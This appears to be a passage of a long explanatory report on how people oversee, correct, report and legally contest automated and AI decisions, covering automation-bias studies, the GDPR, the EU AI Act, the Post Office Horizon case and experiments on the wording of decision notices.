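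Experience reduces professionals' tendency to follow wrong machine suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

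Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) seem to have been much harder to mislead. They first judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgment in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but a larger share of those in which the AI was wrong. Forming their own judgment first may also have protected the experts.

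Some reviewers do the AI's task themselves to check its work, without being asked. The participants in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) were supposed to oversee an AI that graded tests, but most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results. This is a thorough way to find errors, but it takes at least as long as grading without the AI, so an employer who bought the software to save time is unlikely to allow it for long.

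In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, they corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable opinion of AI. They weren't professionals, and participants' carelessness may explain some of the automation bias that studies report. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work.

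### When professionals overrule good advice

Professionals also overrule machines that are right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had overridden recommendations at random. A defendant whose judge often overrules the algorithm gets human attention, but that attention may not help correct errors.

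*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups went against correct advice in about 45% of cases and followed incorrect advice in only 4% to 9%. These are percentages of all cases, so they may partly reflect how often the advice was right. Someone who simply made a mistake after receiving correct advice would also count as having rejected it.

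Radiologists can be too sceptical as well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In a breast-screening trial called ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists discussed suspicious mammograms and decided which women to recall for more tests. They recalled a smaller proportion of the women flagged by AI than of those flagged by a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. The researchers suspect the radiologists underestimated the AI, but acknowledge that the AI may have flagged images with less obvious signs of cancer. They planned to check whether the radiologists had dismissed more real cancers among the women flagged by AI.

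These results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to defer to machines. They also show that an organisation can't prove its oversight works by citing how often staff override the software. Staff could change 10% of its decisions and still leave every error in place if they changed only correct ones.

Human review worked well in a large trial in American child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of social workers who decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of entering foster care. They looked at the score in at least 73% of these decisions but didn't follow it mechanically. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could consult the score, although the overall rate of investigation didn't change.

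Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They couldn't test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide by itself was legally and practically impossible. The workers had some advantages that the bail judges and radiologists may have lacked. They knew what the caller had just alleged, which the score didn't include, and they discussed each family in teams of about five.

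Even so, reviewers may not examine every score equally. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers ignored mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If a program wrongly gave a child in danger a mid-range score, the score itself would probably not prompt anyone to question it.

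### Correcting an error without reporting it

Correcting a machine's error helps one person, while reporting it can help everyone affected by the same fault. Suppose a marking program gives 200 pupils too few points because it can't read a certain way of writing fractions, and 40 teachers each receive five of the scripts. If every teacher corrects three of the five marks and tells nobody, 80 pupils still have the wrong mark, and the program will repeat the error next year. One report could lead the school to check all 200.

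Professionals may often correct machine errors without reporting them. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) examined doctors' feedback on software that drafts notes of their consultations. The researchers warn that doctors who give no feedback may still have safety concerns, because they may fix a faulty note and not mention it. Much of the feedback the researchers received was unrelated to safety.

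National records have similar gaps. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites an analysis of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning. About 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. If professionals routinely caught and reported machine errors, we might expect more near misses than cases of harm. The low share of near misses suggests that caught errors are seldom reported, although systems built to collect reports of harm will receive more of those anyway. The review concludes that such reports can't reliably show how often AI causes harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* also questions how well the main US database captures problems specific to AI.

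Reports can also show that staff missed or ignored a correct warning. During the ten-week trial in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinics filed 12 patient safety reports, seven from the group using an AI assistant and five from the group without it. Independent reviewers found no case where the AI's suggestions had created a new risk. In three of the seven cases from the AI group, the assistant had issued an alert that would probably have prevented or reduced harm if clinicians had seen it or acted on it. One of these three patients, an infant, died. Twelve reports are too few to compare the two groups, and they include only problems that somebody noticed and reported.

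None of this research compares how often professionals report a machine's errors with how often they report a colleague's, so it can't show whether perceived impartiality affects reporting. Perceived impartiality could make reporting easier, because a nurse who reports a program doesn't have to accuse anyone she works with. But she might also treat the error as a glitch that isn't worth reporting, especially if she has already fixed it.

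Mui, Sittig and Labkoff propose in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) that hospitals review individual AI errors and near misses, much as doctors already meet to discuss cases that went wrong. Staff would preserve the facts of each case, work out how the software and its user contributed, and make somebody responsible for fixing the cause. Hospitals could also share anonymised cases with one another. The proposal still needs testing, including whether it would help hospitals detect more errors and stop them from recurring.

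## What the law gives people who want to contest an automated decision

The law can require an organisation to hear objections to an automated decision, or to check its software even if nobody objects. How much a rule helps people depends on who has to start the challenge, what the organisation must tell them, and who has to show that the decision was wrong. A right that takes effect only when someone complains does little for people who believe the machine was impartial and never suspect an error.

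### The case for an individual right

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in 2021 for a right to contest significant AI decisions, including those made by private companies. American proposals at the time relied mostly on audits and assessments of whole systems and largely ignored due process, which here means giving an affected person notice and a fair chance to be heard. Kaminski and Urban contrasted these proposals with European law, which combines both approaches.

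They also looked for models in older law, such as the Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers disputed credit card charges in the United States. A cardholder has 60 days to object in writing. After that, most of the effort falls to the card company, which must investigate and has at most 90 days to correct the bill or explain why it is right. She can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. She still has to notice the charge, but her bill lists it, while a rejected job applicant gets nothing as useful as an itemised bill.

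Critics object that individual rights are a poor remedy for harm spread thinly over many people. If a faulty program overcharges 100,000 insurance customers by £10 each, they lose £1 million in total, but if complaining takes £40 worth of time, it isn't worthwhile even for a customer who is certain to win. An audit or a group claim would suit this case much better. The objection is weaker when somebody loses a job or a benefit, because they have a lot at stake and may know the fact that proves the mistake.

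Companies may also be poor judges of complaints against themselves. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021) quotes Kaminski, who doubts that a company can give its users an adequate process and fair results when its interests differ from theirs.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22(1) prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises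 automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

The person has to start the challenge. The organisation normally has a month to respond and can't usually charge a fee. It must also be able to show that it complies with the GDPR. But Article 22 doesn't specify who must show that a particular decision was wrong, or what counts as wrong. A bank could listen to a refused borrower, confirm that its model had applied the bank's own threshold, and uphold the refusal.

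Freiesleben and colleagues argue for a broader reading of the law, in which people could get any evidence that helps them understand how the decision was made, not just the output of current explanation tools. They also cite Recital 71, which calls for statistical procedures that minimise errors. Such procedures would help people who never complain, but a recital guides how a law is interpreted and doesn't create a binding duty by itself.

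The GDPR does little to make sure people know that a decision was automated. Organisations have to disclose automated decision-making when they collect someone's data, often in a long privacy notice, and again if that person asks. Article 22 doesn't require them to tell a rejected applicant that the decision was automated. If she assumes that a person read her form, she has no reason to ask.

The word "solely" also limits the right. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt whether a right to an explanation would be effective, partly because many automated decisions fall outside these rules. If a clerk confirms each of a program's refusals, the bank can argue that a human decided. But a human's involvement doesn't ensure that errors get corrected. The Greek teachers, for example, left much of a harsh mark in place.

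### When a credit score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan because of information from SCHUFA asked how it had calculated her score. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the agency gave her only general information and said the details were secret. SCHUFA also argued that it made no decisions, since lenders chose whom to lend to. Workday makes a similar argument about employers in Derek Mobley's case.

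The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the borrower could find that nobody had to explain the refusal. The lender wouldn't know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency would owe her no explanation because it hadn't refused the loan.

The law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the ruling also treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The law firm Michalsons explains that the case then returned to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law allowed this kind of scoring.

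A borrower in the same position can now argue that the agency owes her an explanation and the protections of Article 22. But a corrected score doesn't oblige anyone to lend to her. The ruling also doesn't settle how heavily a lender must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A lender that treats the score as one factor among several may still fall outside the rule.

### What the explanation must contain

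In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Vienna city authority then declined to enforce that ruling because it thought the agency had already told her enough, so she went back to court.

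The CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) required the agency to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, clearly enough for CK to understand which of her personal data it had used and how. Handing over a complex formula wouldn't be enough. In its press release, the CJEU added that the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

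An organisation that claims the information is a trade secret must still show it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a review behind closed doors.

This improves on the general information that SCHUFA provided. However, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such a statement can show her how to qualify next time but will rarely show that the refusal was wrong. The Austrian customer had stronger evidence, because a good score was hard to reconcile with a refusal, but most people never see such a contradiction in their own case.

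A newer EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, deals with notice more directly. A lender that rejects an application after an automated credit assessment must tell the applicant that the assessment was automated. She can then give her own view, request a review and ask for a human to explain the assessment. This right applies even if the processing was only partly automated. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR as an important guide to what the explanation must contain, because the two laws use similar language.

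### The AI Act and its new timetable

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that rely on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists the relevant uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. If she asks, the organisation using the system must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

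Adding a clerk to the process doesn't avoid this rule, because under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). Some systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, are exempt, but the provider assesses for itself whether its system qualifies.

Article 86 entitles people only to an explanation. An applicant who learns that an AI ranked her last would need another law, such as the GDPR or a ban on discrimination, to get the ranking changed.

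Article 86 is also of little use yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the European Union adopted in July 2026, did not change the article's text. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which provisions without a special date, including Article 86, apply from 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Until then, it is doubtful that Article 86 covers any system, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that its practical reach depends on the later date.

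The same postponement covers an organisation's duty to tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. That notice matters most to people who would not otherwise think to ask for an explanation.

Under the Omnibus, the Act applies to most high-risk systems already in use on the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means a bank could start using a scoring program in November 2027, never redesign it, and never have to give a customer an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

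Article 22 of the GDPR hasn't changed. The Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025, in a separate bill. The digital rights network EDRi, which thought the rewrite would weaken the article, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft by the member states appeared to have dropped the rewrite. The member states agreed their position on the bill on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

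### Human review in Britain and California

Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by machine without needing one of the old exceptions. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

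In return, the organisation must inform people about the automated decisions it makes about them, and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It must inform them even if they don't ask, so the information may reach people who suspect nothing. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", which should make it harder for a firm to rely on a clerk who approves everything. However, the Act doesn't define how much checking is meaningful, and the person still has to start the challenge.

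California's privacy regulations cover automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, healthcare and similar matters when software fully or largely replaces human judgment. A business must notify people before using the software and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who understands the software's output, considers what they submit and has the authority to change the decision.

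The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. They don't apply to government agencies, so they wouldn't cover a benefits system like Michigan's MiDAS. Neither the British nor the Californian rule requires the organisation to prove to a complainant that its decision was right.

### When courts presume that the computer is right

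English courts assume at first that a computer was working correctly. Anyone who disagrees has to point to some evidence that it wasn't. If they do, the party relying on the computer has to show that its evidence is sound.

Criminal courts used to require a party who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended abolishing this requirement in 1997. It thought the test was becoming impractical as computers grew more complex, and accepted that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by wrong data entry. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and courts returned to the older presumption that machines were working properly.

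This suited the Post Office, which was introducing an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions itself.

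Because courts presumed that computers worked properly, the Post Office could rely on Horizon's figures without first proving that the system was reliable. A sub-postmaster could challenge the figures by producing evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that might have shown one. Helpline staff told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having problems, which made it harder to suspect the software. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more Horizon data before she was convicted of theft and jailed in 2010.

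The presumption also invites a mistake about probability. Suppose a system handles weekly accounts for 10,000 branches and creates a false shortfall in only 1 of every 10,000 accounts. That sounds reliable, but it produces

10,000 × 52 ÷ 10,000 = 52

false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause another 100 real ones, about a third of all shortfalls are the computer's fault. These figures are invented, but they show why a system's general reliability says little about the cases that end up in court. Prosecutors don't pick accounts at random. They pick the ones that look wrong.

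The Post Office's conduct contributed to the convictions, as did the presumption. About 550 sub-postmasters brought a group claim, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had seriously failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. A prosecutor who withheld evidence of known faults might also have been willing to state, under the old section 69, that the computer was working. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

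Reform of the presumption has been much slower. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025, which did not itself change the law. The ministry wanted to avoid requiring proof of reliability for routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, suggested a compromise. A party relying on software would first disclose records of the software's known faults, changes and audits. If those records raised doubts, the party would have to prove that the software was reliable. This would help defendants who can show that nobody has ruled out a bug, even if they can't identify one.

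### The scores that Houston's teachers couldn't check

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD*, the case discussed in the first section, the school district scored teachers by their pupils' test results, using software whose maker claimed its workings as trade secrets, according to Pursuit. The court didn't make the teachers prove an error that they had no means of finding.

In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. They didn't have to show that any particular score was wrong. The judge pointed out that a data entry mistake or a glitch in the code could make a score wrong. Even a known mistake might go uncorrected, because recalculating one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores.

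Misra's lawyers couldn't get enough data to prove a fault, which helped the prosecution, whereas in Houston the lack of data counted against the district. The Houston judge also treated trade secrets differently from the CJEU. The company could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on unverifiable scores.

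The ruling has limited reach because it came before a trial and doesn't bind other courts. It also depended on the constitutional right to due process, which protects people from government bodies. Steven Bellovin notes in *Contestability* that the US Constitution or a statute often requires that people be able to challenge a government decision. A teacher at a private school, or an applicant rejected by one of Workday's customers, would need a different law.

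The Houston teachers also had advantages that many people subject to automated decisions lack. They knew software had scored them, could compare the result with their own experience of their work, and belonged to a union that could sue the district.

### Rules that don't wait for a complaint

Most of these rights are useful only to somebody who already has doubts.

| Rule | Who starts the challenge | What the person learns | Who has to show error | Position in late 2026 |
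|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person, though the ban applies without her | General notice when the organisation collects data; an explanation on request | Not settled by Article 22 | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | No right to a correction | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| UK Act of 2025 | The person | Information about automated decisions, without asking | Not specified | In force |
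| California regulations | The person | Notice before use; more on request | Not specified | Existing users must comply by January 2027 |
| English presumption | Whoever disputes the computer's record | Whatever the other side discloses | At first, whoever disputes the record | Call for evidence closed in 2025 |
| Houston ruling | The employee | Enough to check the score, or the employer may not be able to use it | The employee doesn't have to prove a wrong score | Settled in 2017 |

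In the invented system from earlier, people contest 160 of the 800 wrong decisions. Suppose another 80 people suspect a mistake but think contesting it would be too much trouble. If a new right led all of them to contest, reviewers would fix 64 more errors, assuming they still corrected 80% of those they saw. The other 560 people suspect nothing, so the right wouldn't change their decisions.

Better notice could help some of them but discourage others from contesting. If people learn from a refusal letter that a machine made the decision, those who distrust machines may look for a mistake, while those who think machines are impartial may feel reassured. As Robodebt showed, even a person who knows a decision is wrong may struggle to disprove it. Requiring the organisation to prove its case after a complaint would help, but only people who complained.

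Some rules can help the other 560. Data protection authorities can investigate an organisation without a complaint and enforce the ban in Article 22(1). Under Article 80 of the GDPR, member states can also let non-profit groups complain without instructions from any individual, which helps when a harm is too small or too hidden for one person to pursue. But finding that an automated decision was unlawful doesn't establish that it was inaccurate, and a bank could comply by adding a conscientious human reviewer and still refuse the wrong people.

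The AI Act addresses accuracy more directly. It will require high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy and human oversight, and to be designed so that overseers stay aware of automation bias. These duties apply whether or not anyone complains, but for Annex III systems they start only in December 2027. The EU's AI Office can investigate some systems on its own initiative. National authorities are responsible for most others, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published after the Omnibus, shows that several member states had yet to appoint theirs.

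The Omnibus also widened the circumstances in which organisations may use sensitive data to look for bias. Such checks could reveal patterns that no rejected applicant would notice. But the law expressly creates no obligation to run them on systems outside the high-risk category.

None of the European, British or Californian rules described here specifically requires an organisation to review a random sample of uncontested decisions. American states already have to do this for refused unemployment claims.

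## What a decision notice can say to keep people alert to error

An organisation that never reviews uncontested decisions relies on the people it turns down to notice its mistakes. Often they have only the notice to go on, and even where the law requires an explanation, the organisation chooses most of the wording. A bank could describe its program as objective, warn that programs can be biased, state how often this one is wrong, or give reasons for the refusal. Researchers have tested something close to each of these, though mostly by asking people how fair a decision seemed.

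### A reminder that AI can copy human bias

Choi and Chao tested a bias reminder, a short statement that AI systems can reproduce human biases, in the fifth of their studies on adverse decisions at work. They preregistered the design, sample size and analysis plan, and recruited 1,208 people online. They excluded 116 who couldn't summarise the story accurately or who misremembered what was decided or who decided it, leaving 1,092 participants, mostly Europeans and Africans.

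Participants imagined losing a bonus after a dispute with a colleague. An HR manager decided the dispute for one group, and an AI system decided it for the other two. The manager and the AI used the same company manuals, so neither had better information. One of the AI groups also read a paragraph, presented as news they had seen, which began by stating that "AI algorithms learn to replicate human decisions". According to the paragraph, organisations train AI on managers' past decisions, the AI identifies the factors most associated with those decisions, and it "can actually learn to replicate human biases" if the managers were biased.

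Without the reminder, participants rated the AI as fairer than the manager. Choi and Chao conclude that with the reminder, participants no longer saw a difference. The published figures don't quite support this, because the way they coded the groups compares each one with the average of all three, not with the manager. The AI without the reminder scored 0.14 points above that average, and the AI with the reminder scored 0.01 above it. The three differences have to add up to zero, so the manager scored 0.15 below:

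AI's lead without the reminder = 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29

AI's lead with the reminder = 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16

The reminder therefore closed a little under half of the gap. If the groups were about equal in size, this drop of 0.13 points has a 95% interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.34, so it could be due to chance. By making the AI seem less fair, the reminder also made the decision seem less acceptable, but only by about 0.09 points.

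Participants read the warning as news, so this wasn't quite a test of a notice, either. If a bank printed the same warning on its own letters, customers might think the bank unusually honest and trust it more.

### More suspicious or better at spotting errors

Choi and Chao didn't vary whether the ruling was right, so they couldn't measure whether the reminder helped people spot errors. Someone who had become suspicious of every AI decision could have given the same ratings as someone who had become better at recognising wrong ones.

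The difference matters to the people who review appeals. Suppose the organisation in the earlier invented example, where 800 of 10,000 adverse decisions were wrong, tries two new notices. One makes people 50% more likely to contest any decision, while the other helps them recognise wrong ones.

| | Original notice | More suspicion | Better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions contested | 160 | 240 | 240 |
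| Right decisions contested | 460 | 690 | 460 |
| Appeals | 620 | 930 | 700 |
| Errors fixed | 128 | 192 | 192 |
| Right decisions overturned | 23 | about 35 | 23 |

Making people more suspicious fixes 64 more errors, but reviewers have to read 310 more appeals to fix them, compared with 80 if people get better at recognising errors.

A bias reminder seems more likely to produce suspicion. A borrower who reads that the program may have copied somebody's prejudice can't see that prejudice in her own case, and the reminder doesn't help her notice that the bank has recorded the wrong salary. More specific information about bias may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 participants denied parole more accurately when the AI's advice came with an explanation of its bias, though their overall accuracy didn't change.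 This is weak evidence about refusal letters, because the bias figures were randomly generated and the participants were judging other people's cases.

### A promise of fairness that made no difference

If a claim of objectivity discourages appeals, it probably does so by making the decision seem fairer. The closest test of this is in *AI-Based Decision Making*, where Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 329 students in 39 courses at a German university. The students had just received a topic for a presentation or project.

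Students first entered their preferences in an online tool. In some courses, the lecturer announced that an AI would allocate the topics and that the lecturer would have no say. In the others, lecturers said they would do it themselves, then took a break of two or three minutes to make this believable. The same simple matching program actually did the work every time. In 20 of the courses, the lecturer also told students twice that the process was fair, and the survey reminded them of this. The students' average fairness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were almost the same in all four groups:

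| | Told that the process was fair | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.78 | 3.66 |
| Lecturer | 3.79 | 3.77 |

Esch and colleagues analysed these ratings with Bayes factors, which compare two explanations of the same data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

The Bayes factor was 0.19 for both the label and the fairness claim, so in each case the data were about five times as likely if there was no effect. The evidence that students' liking for their topic mattered was very strong, with a factor above 10⁴². But they rated the topic after the allocation, so some may have liked it less because the process annoyed them.

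Choi and Chao's results suggest that the AI would have an advantage among students who disliked their topic. Esch and colleagues found evidence against this too. Their data were about eleven times as likely if the label's effect didn't depend on how much students liked the result as they were if it did.

These findings are evidence against the idea that an organisation can suppress appeals simply by describing its decisions as objective. If that claim doesn't make a process seem fairer, it can't reduce appeals by changing how fair people think the process is. However, the lecturers promised fairness rather than freedom from human bias, and nobody asked the students whether they wanted to appeal.

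The stakes were also low. A student who gets her third choice of topic has little reason to examine who chose it, whereas Choi and Chao's participants imagined losing a bonus or a job. Esch and colleagues recommend testing much worse outcomes. Unlike a refused borrower, who usually knows nobody at the bank, the students may also have trusted their lecturer already, so a promise of fairness would have added little.

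### Reasons that reassure people

Giving reasons has a clearer effect on perceived fairness. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about three requests. An asylum seeker wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual nursery place for her daughter, and a graduate wanted to join a master's course. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

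The letters also gave different kinds of reasons, or none. The table shows how much each kind raised the average fairness rating on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason.

| Reason | Wording in the nursery letter | Official decided | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The applicable regulations determine who gets a place | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the nurseries chosen | +0.34 | +0.48 |
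| Rule, and what would have changed the result | She could have had an offer if she had considered nurseries further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule, and why this request failed | The nurseries she chose have no free places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Giving individual reasons raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of officials' decisions. When no reason was given, participants rated an automated decision 0.58 points less fair than an official's. With either kind of individual reason, the gap shrank to about 0.2. This fits what Binns and colleagues heard from interviewees, who complained that computers take no account of the individual.

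It is worrying that the empty reason, a sentence about the applicable regulations, made the refusal seem fairer even though it gave the mother nothing to check. An individual reason is more useful because she can phone the nurseries and ask whether they are full. But if she doesn't phone, a false reason may reassure her as much as a true one. Henning and Langenbach didn't test false reasons or ask about appeals, so it isn't clear whether individual reasons would lead people to contest more wrong decisions or fewer.

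General information about a system may not reassure people. In *AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025), 929 people in Germany stated their preferences for work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places, which an AI supposedly allocated. Some were told nothing about how the AI worked, while others read a short list of the factors it considered or a long technical explanation with a diagram of a neural network. The researchers found strong evidence that the amount of information had no overall effect on perceived fairness, trust or acceptance. The amount made no more difference to people who missed out than to people who got what they wanted.

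This seems to conflict with Henning and Langenbach's finding that a general rule made decisions seem fairer. Timing might explain the difference. Their participants read the rule in the same letter as the decision, while people in the allocation study read about the AI before they knew the result. A reason may have more effect once somebody has been refused and wants to know why, but neither study tested this.

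### When an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing

Most experiments on whether people detect wrong decisions study people who use an AI's advice, not people it has refused. Their results suggest that a well-written explanation can make errors harder to notice.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people an AI's predictions about whether pupils had passed a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. The AI was wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

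None of the explanations reliably changed how accurate people were, but people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. In an analysis they had not preregistered, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions. Explanations increased agreement with the wrong predictions as much as with the right ones, and in some cases more.

A refused borrower has an advantage over these participants because she knows her own finances, but she lacks the feedback they got after every answer about whether they had been right.

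An explanation that gives the evidence for and against a decision may be safer. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reported illegal online content with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Its mistakes reduced their accuracy less when they used "Evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against an answer instead of defending a recommendation. The benefit was smaller for one type of mistake, and when the AI was right, people decided faster with a conventional explanation. A bank could use this approach by listing what counted for and against an applicant.

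Warnings can help people who use AI advice, too. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve people's judgment about when to rely on a language model. In earlier research, Marusich and other colleagues found that people made better decisions when they could see how uncertain each prediction was. Showing uncertainty has an advantage over a bias reminder because the warning can be stronger when a decision is less certain.

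The wording of a decision notice can only help people who read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that a research team assumed participants would read all of an AI's explanations in detail, then found from the data that the assumption was wrong. Those participants had agreed to take part in a study, and someone opening a refusal letter may skim it even faster.

### What a refused borrower can check

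Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that telling people what would have changed the result is an inefficient way to detect errors in the data. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan after recording her salary as £24,000 instead of £34,000. If paying off a credit card would also have got her the loan, the bank could truthfully tell her that and never mention her salary.

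The bank can also choose the statements that suit it. It can tell a borrower who suspects discrimination which debts to pay off, when she needs to know whether it would have accepted her if she had been younger or a man. To rule out discrimination by sex, race, age and disability, separately and in combination, the bank would have to test 15 changes (2⁴ − 1), even with only one alternative for each characteristic, and 63 with six characteristics. Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the program a limited number of their own what-if questions.

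Showing the borrower her record is a simpler way to expose a wrong salary. Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that people should be able to see the personal data used in a decision.

An error rate can mislead a refused applicant if the bank reports the wrong one. Suppose the bank's program decides 100,000 applications. It refuses 10,000, including 800 it should have approved, and approves 200 it should have refused. The bank could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, because only 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions were wrong. But a refused applicant needs the error rate among refusals, which is 8%.

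Bambauer and Risch's survey found that people use error rates when choosing who should decide. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) varied both error rates and explanations in job seekers' choices between hiring systems. But disclosing the true error rate could discourage someone who has already been refused from contesting. For the woman in the first section, contesting was worthwhile only if the chance of error was above about 13%, so she might give up if the bank told her that 8% of refusals were wrong.

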